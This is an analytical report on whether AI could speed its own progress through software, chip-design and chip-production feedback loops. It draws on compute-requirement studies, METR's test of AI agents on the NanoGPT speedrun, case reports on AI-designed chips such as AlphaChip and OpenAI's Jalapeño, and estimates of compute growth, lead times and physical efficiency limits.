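An algorithm that helps only in large training runs may still take little compute to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

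About half of the innovations would have been possible if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if each project had only eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. A quarter used almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model. The Transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on eight older chips with about a hundredth of the combined speed of eight H100s.

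Comparing Barnett's count with Gundlach's results separates two meanings of "compute bottleneck", a limit on discovering algorithms and a limit on benefiting from them. The Transformer's inventors used about 300 times less compute than the 2023 training runs in which it was worth a 352-fold gain, so computing power hardly limited its discovery but did limit its benefit. An AI company with its present chips would have far more than eight H100s for experiments, so Barnett's count supports the expectation that AI researchers will keep making discoveries.

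However, the count includes only published successes. It leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that the papers built on, and later tests of whether an idea still helped in larger models. Those tests may need the most compute. The Epoch review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. An algorithm might also look useless in small models but work very well in large ones, and researchers who couldn't do large runs would discard it. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues found that very few matter much.

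Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop each new one also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If discoveries required this growth, making ten years of progress in one year would take experiments about 10,000 times as large by the end of that year, which no fixed stock of chips could provide. If researchers used more compute only because they had more, the trend is little evidence of how much they needed. Barnett leans towards this second explanation and expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop bad ones earlier.

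### AI agents on a budget

These experiments all involve algorithms that people discovered. METR (2026) tested how much progress AI agents make by themselves in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR measures the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To estimate the cost of human improvements, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the hours of work behind each record. Together, these rough methods suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

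The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that METR could confirm when it repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of that speed-up, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". For comparison, people had put in about $250,000 worth of work since the contest began.

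The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because it includes chips in their costs but not in the human costs. Experiments made up 70–90% of what most of the agents spent, and METR thinks a better set-up would waste less. But it doubts that cheaper experiments would increase the largest speed-up the agents reached.

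Gains leveled off as spending rose. METR's explanation is that an agent quickly makes the improvements it is capable of and then has little left to do, so running it twice doesn't double the gain. The three newest models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget brought only about the same gain as the last. At that rate, going from $1,000 to $8,000 would add only about as much as going from $125 to $1,000.

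Human progress didn't level off in the same way. Each 1% improvement cost about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Taken literally, this means that ideas were not getting harder to find and that *r* was extremely high, although METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The contestants usually tried out ideas on a single chip, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The agents found less, although they had 32 chips.

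That supports the view that better thinking can replace compute, at least when a training run takes two minutes. It also suggests that millions of copies of Opus 4.8 would have added little here, because they would all have tried the same kinds of ideas. A more capable model might find improvements that Opus 4.8 couldn't, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Models went from finding nothing to finding one or two human-sized improvements in less than a year.

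Anthropic has reported far larger gains. On a task in which its models speed up training code, the speedup rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. But code can become 52 times faster only if it starts out at least 52 times slower than necessary. The same gain on the NanoGPT record would bring it below two seconds. METR warns that agents may solve "toy" problems well without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised. Anthropic's results show that AI is getting much better at removing waste, which helps companies whose code is inefficient. METR's test is a better guide to how long the improvements could continue.

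### Varying researchers and compute separately

None of these studies measures how much progress the same researchers would make with more or less compute. Ho and Whitfill proposed to find out by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate. They also wanted experiments on how well algorithms from small training runs work in larger ones, and on how much software progress comes from data. Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues describe a fuller version of the compute-budget experiment that randomly varies both labour and compute.

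The simplest version of the experiment would give some teams extra researchers, some extra chips, some both and some neither. If extra researchers helped only in teams that also got extra chips, a software explosion would be very unlikely. If they helped almost as much without the chips, the main objection to such an explosion would be much weaker.

The experiments would have to make large changes to the number of researchers or the amount of compute. With the constant-elasticity formula and equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up research by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 33% if ρ is −1. A real trial could hardly tell these apart, yet adding researchers alone could speed up research without limit if ρ is 0, and could at most double its speed if ρ is −1. The cheapest alternative that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers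 or twice the compute, has the same problem.

Hiring a thousand times as many people is impossible, but a trial could create the same imbalance by cutting a team's compute to a thousandth of its usual level. Under the formula, the team would then work at 3.2% of its usual speed if ρ is 0, and at 0.2% if ρ is −1. That sixteenfold difference should be visible even in noisy data. The trial would have to last long enough for people to adapt, because a team that had just lost most of its compute would do badly at first whatever the true value of ρ. Cunningham and colleagues mention another option, which is to use AI agents as the labour. Adding agents costs much less than hiring people, and the software loop would also use agents, but the result would apply only to agents about as capable as the ones in the trial.

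Apparently nobody has published such an experiment. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they wanted from AI companies and described it as expensive. A small trial also couldn't show whether the resulting algorithms work in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing this takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

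## Case reports of AI improving chips and their use

Engineers at Google and OpenAI already use AI to design chips and to get more work out of the chips they have. Their projects are the most direct evidence about the chip-design loop, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

### From specification to chip

A new chip goes through a long series of steps. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* lists the design steps, and AI now plays some part in most of them:

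| Step | What happens | What AI does so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Engineers decide what the chip must do and which processing units, memories and connections it needs | Helps compare options |
| Logic | They describe the circuits in code, usually in a language such as Verilog | Writes code and improves single circuits |
| Verification | They check that the logic gives the right results | Writes some of the checks |
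| Synthesis | Software turns the code into a network of small standard components | Little in published cases, but startups are working on it |
| Layout | Engineers and software place the components and connect them with wires | Places the largest blocks in some Google chips |
| Signoff | Engineers check timing and power, then send the design to a factory, which is called tape-out | Little in published cases, but startups are working on it |
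| Manufacture | A factory prints the chips | Speeds up some simulations |

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives 18 to 36 months as the time it takes to design a leading-edge chip. The cost is about $600–650 million for the 3-nanometre generation, and 50–70% of that pays for human labour. (Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, which sells faster chip design.)

AI can increase computing power in three ways. Better software gets more work out of existing chips as soon as it is installed. A better chip design gets more work out of the same manufacturing process, but only in newly made chips. A new process takes the longest, but it improves the transistors in every design that uses it.

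### Getting more from existing chips

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses AI to improve computer programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system uses the best versions as starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes three improvements to the use of existing chips:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. Google had used it for over a year by then.
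- A better way to split up large matrix multiplications made one important program in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.
- Low-level changes made FlashAttention, a program for a central step in Transformers, up to 32.5% faster.

The time saved by speeding up one program is limited by that program's share of the training run. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortens the whole run by 1%, the program took up only about 5% of the run, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

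AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the 1% saving in Gemini's training time can help improve AlphaEvolve itself. Suppose Google trains one model after another and each takes 100 days. With the saving, each takes 99 days, and after ten models the company is ten days ahead. The eleventh model also takes 99 days, so a one-off saving makes progress about 1% faster, but the speedup doesn't grow.

The gains compound only if each new model finds another saving. If ten models in a row each cut training time by 1%, a 100-day run shrinks to 100 × 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 days. Each discovery shortens the search for the next by about 1% at most, so progress slows if each is 2% harder to make than the last. For comparison, if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they gain 1% about every three days.

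The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a program of this kind used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a later case in which the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Faster searches can speed up the loop even if each discovery is small, as long as enough discoveries remain.

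OpenAI has reported larger gains on Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written programs for selected parts of one model run 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as programs written by human experts. But the experts had not had long to optimise their code for a new chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that throughput more than doubled in some settings in less than two weeks. As with Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of training code, the size of the gain depends on how much waste there was to remove.

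### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

Google's AlphaChip handles one part of chip layout, placing large blocks such as memory arrays. A chip can have hundreds of these blocks and millions of smaller components, and the positions of the blocks affect the chip's wire length, speed and power use. AlphaChip puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then arranges the smaller components in clusters, and AlphaChip receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. It learns by trial and error to improve this score, and practice on earlier designs is supposed to help it with new ones.

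Google's researchers claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". In 2022, a second team at Google found that simulated annealing, a much older method that tries many random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, did better if properly implemented. A 2023 conference paper by academic researchers also questioned the results.

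Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (*That Chip Has Sailed*, 2024) replied that the academics had not run the method as published. They said the academics had skipped the practice on earlier designs, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on old chip technology. In one of Google's own tests, AlphaChip took 48 hours without practice to approach the result it reached in six hours with practice. Goldie and colleagues also say that a committee at Google found the second team's conclusions unsupported by its data. *Nature* investigated, reviewed the paper again and published an addendum in September 2024, which Goldie and colleagues say upheld the work.

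The academics then repeated their tests with the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) covers these tests in its current version, which describes the situation as of November 2025. The academics added designs for more modern chip technology, doubled the suggested training and used ten times as many processes to collect experience as before. This was still half of Google's number, so they allowed more time.

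The results were mostly unfavourable to AlphaChip. Simulated annealing got the best score in six of nine tests, and the pre-trained AlphaChip got the best score in two. But AlphaChip produced better timing than annealing in six of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one quad-core processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used about 900, and a commercial program from Cadence used fewer than three. The Cadence layout also had 30% less wire than AlphaChip's.

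This answers most of the objections to how the academics ran the method, at least on public designs. Outsiders still can't test the method on the blocks of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Goldie and colleagues say that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and that the margin over human experts grew each time. They also describe a blind internal test on 20 blocks in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the comparison in detail.

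Google's engineers presumably wouldn't put bad layouts into such expensive chips, so AlphaChip probably works well enough on those designs. But their use of it doesn't show that it beats the best alternative. Researchers have worked on placing blocks for more than half a century, and annealing and Cadence's program are already automatic, so automated layout was already contributing to the old pace of chip improvement. AI strengthens the chip-design loop only if it adds something to these methods, and in independent tests AlphaChip added little or nothing while using far more computation.

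### Better designs on the same process

AlphaEvolve has also rewritten the Verilog for a chip circuit that helps multiply matrices, removing unnecessary bits from a design that engineers had already heavily optimised. Google checked that the new version still gave correct results and put it into an upcoming TPU. A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. Neither announcement gives the area or power saved, so outsiders can't tell how much AlphaEvolve contributes.

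OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance shrank the Jalapeño chip's vector units by 8% and its matrix units by 10%. If these units together filled half the chip, the saving would be 4–5% of its area, a gain that Moore's law brings in about a month and a half.

OpenAI also credits AI with speeding up the project. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development ever for a high-performance chip of its kind. That is two to four times as fast as Sequoia's 18 to 36 months. But Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024, which is only slightly faster than the low end of Sequoia's range.

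The speed may also have had causes other than AI. OpenAI says its models accelerated "parts" of the work and credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers. Broadcom supplied design expertise, and TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* notes that such help can be difficult to replicate in-house. Shan and colleagues see the timeline as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Without a similar project that didn't use AI, we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

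The chip itself appears to be good. OpenAI reports that it does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, so this claim is better supported than most company claims. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, the tests were simpler than typical work with AI agents, and Blackwell uses older memory.

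Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same manufacturing process and type of memory as Jalapeño. Based on the specifications Shan and colleagues give, Jalapeño's peak arithmetic per watt is about equal to Rubin's at Rubin's lower power setting and about 25% higher than at its upper setting. In actual use, Jalapeño produced more text per megawatt than Rubin did in its best public results. Shan and colleagues attribute much of this to an architecture that moves data less. Neither they nor OpenAI say that AI designed that architecture.

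OpenAI didn't design its Jalapeño chip for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so the chip would initially help the feedback loop mainly by running AIs that do research. Even that effect will take time, since OpenAI expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026.

### Startups that want to close the loop

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who helped create AlphaChip, have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence (2025), which announced a plan for AI to design chips that would then train better AI. The company raised $35 million at its launch in December 2025 and another $300 million less than two months later at a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia among the investors.

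Ricursive's system optimises an entire chip at once, whereas conventional design divides the chip into dozens of blocks and optimises each one separately. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie says that if companies could design a chip in a week, they could make custom chips for many more purposes. Elektroniktidningen reports that the company's tools start only after people have finished the specification, architecture, logic and verification. Even completing the remaining steps in a week would leave a large part of the project as slow as before.

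Ricursive has not yet shown that its method produces better chips. When it raised the $300 million, CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that the company had no commercial chip and no public benchmarks. Ricursive has since released Ripple-65B, a general version of the model behind its design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that Ripple-65B scored high on programming tests, but gives no results from chips. Unconventional AI, another startup working on new AI hardware, had raised $475 million by January 2026 without a product either.

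Designing a chip quickly also helps little if the chip performs poorly. SlashGear's *World's First AI-Designed CPU Paves Way For 'Self-Evolving Machines'* describes a 2023 project in which Chinese researchers had AI design a working processor in about five hours, compared with an estimated 5,000 hours for a human team. The processor performed about as well as an Intel 486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

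If quality holds up, however, a faster design cycle could speed up progress considerably. If each new chip does 1.5 times as much work per watt as the last, work per watt grows 22% a year with a new chip every two years, and 50% a year with a new chip every year. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that shorter cycles would also make each chip better suited to its work. Architects now have to guess what AI models will need in 2028, but with a faster process they could design for the models already in use.

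Chip designs can't keep improving indefinitely on one manufacturing process. Factories take months to manufacture each design, and the easy savings in area and data movement eventually run out. Goldie expects demand for computing power to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, which is more than 13 doublings, and a design twice as efficient would supply one of them.

### New processes

The largest past gains in chips came from new processes that fitted more transistors into the same area, and AI has contributed least to these so far. Google DeepMind reports that the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its lithography simulations several-fold. Engineers can use such simulations to predict how light will print a pattern, and faster ones let them test larger designs. But a new process also needs new machines, new materials and many trial runs in a factory, and AlphaEvolve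 didn't speed up any of these.

Better simulations could replace some of the trial runs, but none of these cases includes a process that reached production sooner because of AI.

### How strong the loop is

The chip-design loop already exists in a weak form. OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño, and samples of the chip now run one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab. Where a company has measured AI's contribution separately, it amounts to a few per cent of a chip or a training run. Jalapeño's much larger improvement in work per watt also includes the contributions of OpenAI's and Broadcom's engineers.

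Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly says in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* that he doesn't think the AI found anything human designers couldn't have. Experts recognised the ideas from their own lists, but would have needed another month to get to them. An AI that works through a list faster shortens each project once. To keep accelerating progress, it would also have to add ideas to the list faster than engineers use them up.

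Measuring several generations of chips would show whether this is happening. OpenAI says its second chip is well into development and its third is taking shape. If AI cut the area of the same units by about 10% in each generation, its contribution would be steady. If the reduction rose from 10% to 15% and then 25%, while each chip took less time to design than the last, the loop would be getting stronger. To rule out the effects of bigger budgets and more experienced teams, a company could have two teams design the same block, one with AI and one with only conventional tools, and let outsiders test both designs.

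## How fast computing capacity can grow

A better chip design adds nothing to the feedback loop until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has the power to run them. People still do most of that work, so industry figures show how fast computing capacity grows without an AGI and which delays an AGI would have to shorten.

### More money and better chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives the 90% range as 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. The trend includes an unusual surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at an annual rate of about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI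 also finds that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

This is very fast growth, but the rate hasn't been rising, as it would if a strong chip loop were already at work.

Computing power grows when companies spend more on chips and when each dollar buys a better chip. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of both for 24 kinds of chip. Multiplying spending by performance per dollar gives the following growth:

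| Period | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.1-fold | almost unchanged | 4.0-fold |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Whole period | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |

Over the whole period, spending doubled four times and performance per dollar doubled 1.3 times, so spending accounts for three-quarters of the doublings. In 2025, better chips accounted for slightly more than half. Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market that year, and gains tend to come in spurts with each new generation. Epoch's fitted trend is 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%.

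Some of that 49% doesn't come from better technology. Epoch counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own seems to get more performance per dollar partly because it no longer pays Nvidia's profit margin.

AI-designed chips can directly improve only performance per dollar. Total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, of which performance per dollar contributes 49% growth and spending about 1.7-fold. If AI made chips improve twice as fast, performance per dollar would grow 2.2-fold a year, and total computing power would grow about 3.7-fold instead of 2.5-fold. AI would then have to contribute as much to chip improvement as the whole chip industry does now.

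Growth in raw computing capacity may understate how fast an AI workforce could grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### From design to running chips

The time it takes to get more compute depends on how much a company wants. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 how long each kind of expansion takes:

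| What the company waits for | Its total investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major factory upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

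Designing a leading-edge chip also took 18 to 36 months, according to Sequoia Capital, and Forethought says manufacturing adds many more. Once volume production starts, buyers switch quickly. Blackwell chips rose from a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 60% two quarters later, according to Epoch's sales figures.

A new design also spreads faster when the industry is growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, about two-thirds of the computing power at the end of the year was less than a year old. If production were flat and chips lasted five years, companies would replace a fifth of their chips each year, and chips twice as good would raise total capacity by only 20% in the first year. The chip-design loop therefore needs production to keep growing, even though it is meant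 to work without new factories.

Chip factories need lithography machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, including the wait for the machines, their installation, and the time needed to get most of the printed chips to work. A new factory takes longer because it also needs permits and construction. TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take around three years to build. American environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch expects them to matter less now.

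Adding processors increases computing capacity only if there is enough memory to go with them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. If AI halved the cost of everything except memory, total component costs would fall by only about a sixth.

Securing power often takes as long as building the data centre. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch expects high demand to keep build times for new ones near the low end. It more recently estimated that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. But xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days instead of the typical one or two years. Much of the usual lead time is evidently not physically necessary.

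The largest sites are growing quickly despite these delays. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites rose by about 40% a year.

### What a minimum delay does

Suppose the world's supply of new AI compute doubles in nine months, as it does now, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. As in Yudkowsky's series, infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite time, here 45 months. But if no doubling can take less than six months, the first two take 9 and 7.2 months and every later one takes six. The supply then grows at an ordinary exponential rate, fourfold a year.

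After 45 months, supply has grown about 110-fold. It would have grown almost a thousandfold with a minimum of three months, and 32-fold if every doubling had kept taking nine months. So a minimum delay prevents supply from becoming infinite, but still allows growth much faster than today's.

A minimum doubling time isn't the same as a lead time, though. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, yet supply doubles every nine months, because companies start new sites long before they finish the old ones. A lead time limits growth only when the next project needs something from the last one, such as its chips, its revenue or its lessons. If each round of building multiplies capacity by *m* and takes *D* years, and the next round can't start earlier, capacity grows by a factor of *m*<sup>1/*D*</sup> a year:

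| Length of a round | Each round multiplies capacity by 1.5 | By 2 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.1-fold a year | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 6 months | 2.3-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 year | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 4½ years | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold |

Anyone who argues that delays limit growth therefore has to say how much each round can increase capacity. A fixed two-year delay is a severe limit if each round can only double capacity, but not if each can multiply it by ten. Growth could keep accelerating with a fixed delay if the multiplier *m* rose from one round to the next, but capacity couldn't reach infinity in a finite time, because only a finite number of rounds fit into that time.

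The delay matters most right after an AGI arrives. The AGI could start planning new factories that day, but most of the chips delivered over the next year or two would come from projects that people had already begun. If it enormously improved AI software in that time, it would have to do so mainly with chips already on order.

### Which delays AI could shorten

Design and verification are the easiest steps for AI to speed up, since they are mostly done on computers. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and verify and nine months to print and install. If AI cut the 24 months to two, the cycle would shrink from 33 months to 11. Eliminating design and verification time would still leave nine months, so speeding up those steps alone can shorten this cycle by a factor of 3.7 at most.

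Forethought points out that some improvements in chip technology take effect much sooner than others. Factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design right away, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML has built the improved machines and chipmakers have installed them. AI would therefore probably lead first to better chips made with existing processes, and later to new processes.

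Better planning could save time without any new technology. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, order equipment earlier and build several parts of a site at once. AI might also make demand easier to predict, so investors would commit sooner. But planning can't help if a supplier has already sold the next year's output, and regulators may take just as long to decide even if companies apply faster.

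Physical work would take longer to automate. Forethought expects AI to take over chip production last of the three loops, because it involves mining, transport and construction as well as factory work, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. Even cognitive work on chips may be hard to automate, because experienced engineers outside the AI companies pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, and hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world.

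Forethought doesn't rule out computing capacity eventually doubling within days. It gives the example of fruit flies, whose populations can double their number of brains that quickly. As Forethought acknowledges, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Flies also grow without the ultrapure silicon that chips require. The example is a reason not to treat today's lead times as physical limits, but it provides very little evidence about what a company could do in the first few years after AGI.

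### How much room is left

Forethought also estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits, measured by the growth in effective compute:

| Loop | Main delay now | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip design | many months to refit factories and print chips | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold on Earth |

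The software loop has the shortest delay and the most room for improvement, but the estimate of that room is the least certain. Forethought again starts from the gap between AI training and human learning, which it puts here at 100,000-fold, and adds a very uncertain ten-million-fold gain beyond the human brain. Chip production could grow another billionfold if industry captured all of the sun's energy, but that isn't relevant to any near-term takeoff.

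Computing capacity could grow in very different ways within these limits and delays. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, improvements in software and chip design aren't enough to make progress accelerate, and growth picks up only as AI takes over chip production. In the "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and the hardware feedback loops drive growth later, starting slowly. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before the burst ends. Forethought finds all three fairly plausible. The minimum-delay argument mainly weakens the case for the rapid scenario, which needs an AI clever enough to shorten industrial delays almost as soon as it arrives.

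Of the millionfold room for better chips, Forethought attributes only about a hundredfold to the present kind of chip technology. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, had reached a similar figure by calculating the least energy a chip needs for one operation. (CMOS is the standard technology for making processors.) They counted the energy lost when transistors switch and when wires charge:

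*E* = *QN* + *CLNV*<sup>2</sup>

*Q* is the energy lost per switch, *N* is the number of transistors that switch and wires that charge, *C* is the wires' capacitance (how much charge they hold per volt) per metre, *L* is their average length, and *V* is the voltage. Ho and colleagues sampled each value from a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The central result was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule for four-bit numbers.

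Nvidia's H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. If the energy needed rises with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The remaining improvement is then

(4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> / 16) / (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 207

The uncertainty is a factor of about five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. A 207-fold gain is almost eight doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, engineers would need about 21 years to reach it, or about two if research went ten times as fast. The limit would therefore allow only a short burst of rapid progress in chips.

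It applies only to chips that work like today's. Ho and colleagues assume that chips are digital, store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switching operation as heat. Reversible computing, which recovers some of that energy, and designs that compute inside the memory could in principle do much better. An AGI might develop these faster than people would, but the designs would still need the new machines and factory trials that have the longest delays.

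Energy costs also limit the savings from cheaper chip manufacturing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, the combined cost would fall only 11-fold. Further savings would have to come from cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

### If compute growth slows

Growth in compute could slow and hold AI back instead of accelerating into a hardware explosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a slowdown would delay progress on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes half the time.

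In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments. More compute therefore allows larger training runs and also leads to better algorithms. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at fairly constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. Given these trends, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

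Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which imply that growth in compute will slow from about 2028. On that path, AI would succeed at one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks because AI would reach them after the slowdown had started.

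The model was checked by comparing versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, as the model requires, but there were signs that the gains were tapering off. If they are, the delays would be much longer. For example, the ability to do one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

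Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software explosion because it assumes that extra researchers contribute nothing. In an appendix, they let human researchers contribute, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth lowers growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

That small change depends on the workforce being human. In the same equation, if compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, would make up the whole loss. AI researchers could easily multiply that fast, if they can do the work of human ones and substitute for compute as readily as the equation assumes. The forecast is therefore a reasonable guide if experiments remain the bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that they will.

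Recent progress doesn't fit strict proportionality well either. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. But OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the time horizon METR measures grew almost sevenfold a year after 2023, doubling about every 131 days. Some of the difference could come from OpenAI using a larger share of its chips for research, or from reasoning methods giving a one-time boost.

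### When AI pays for its own chips

Compute growth might not slow if AI brings in enough revenue to pay for more chips. This requires neither robots nor an AGI, and AI companies already have customers and chip suppliers.

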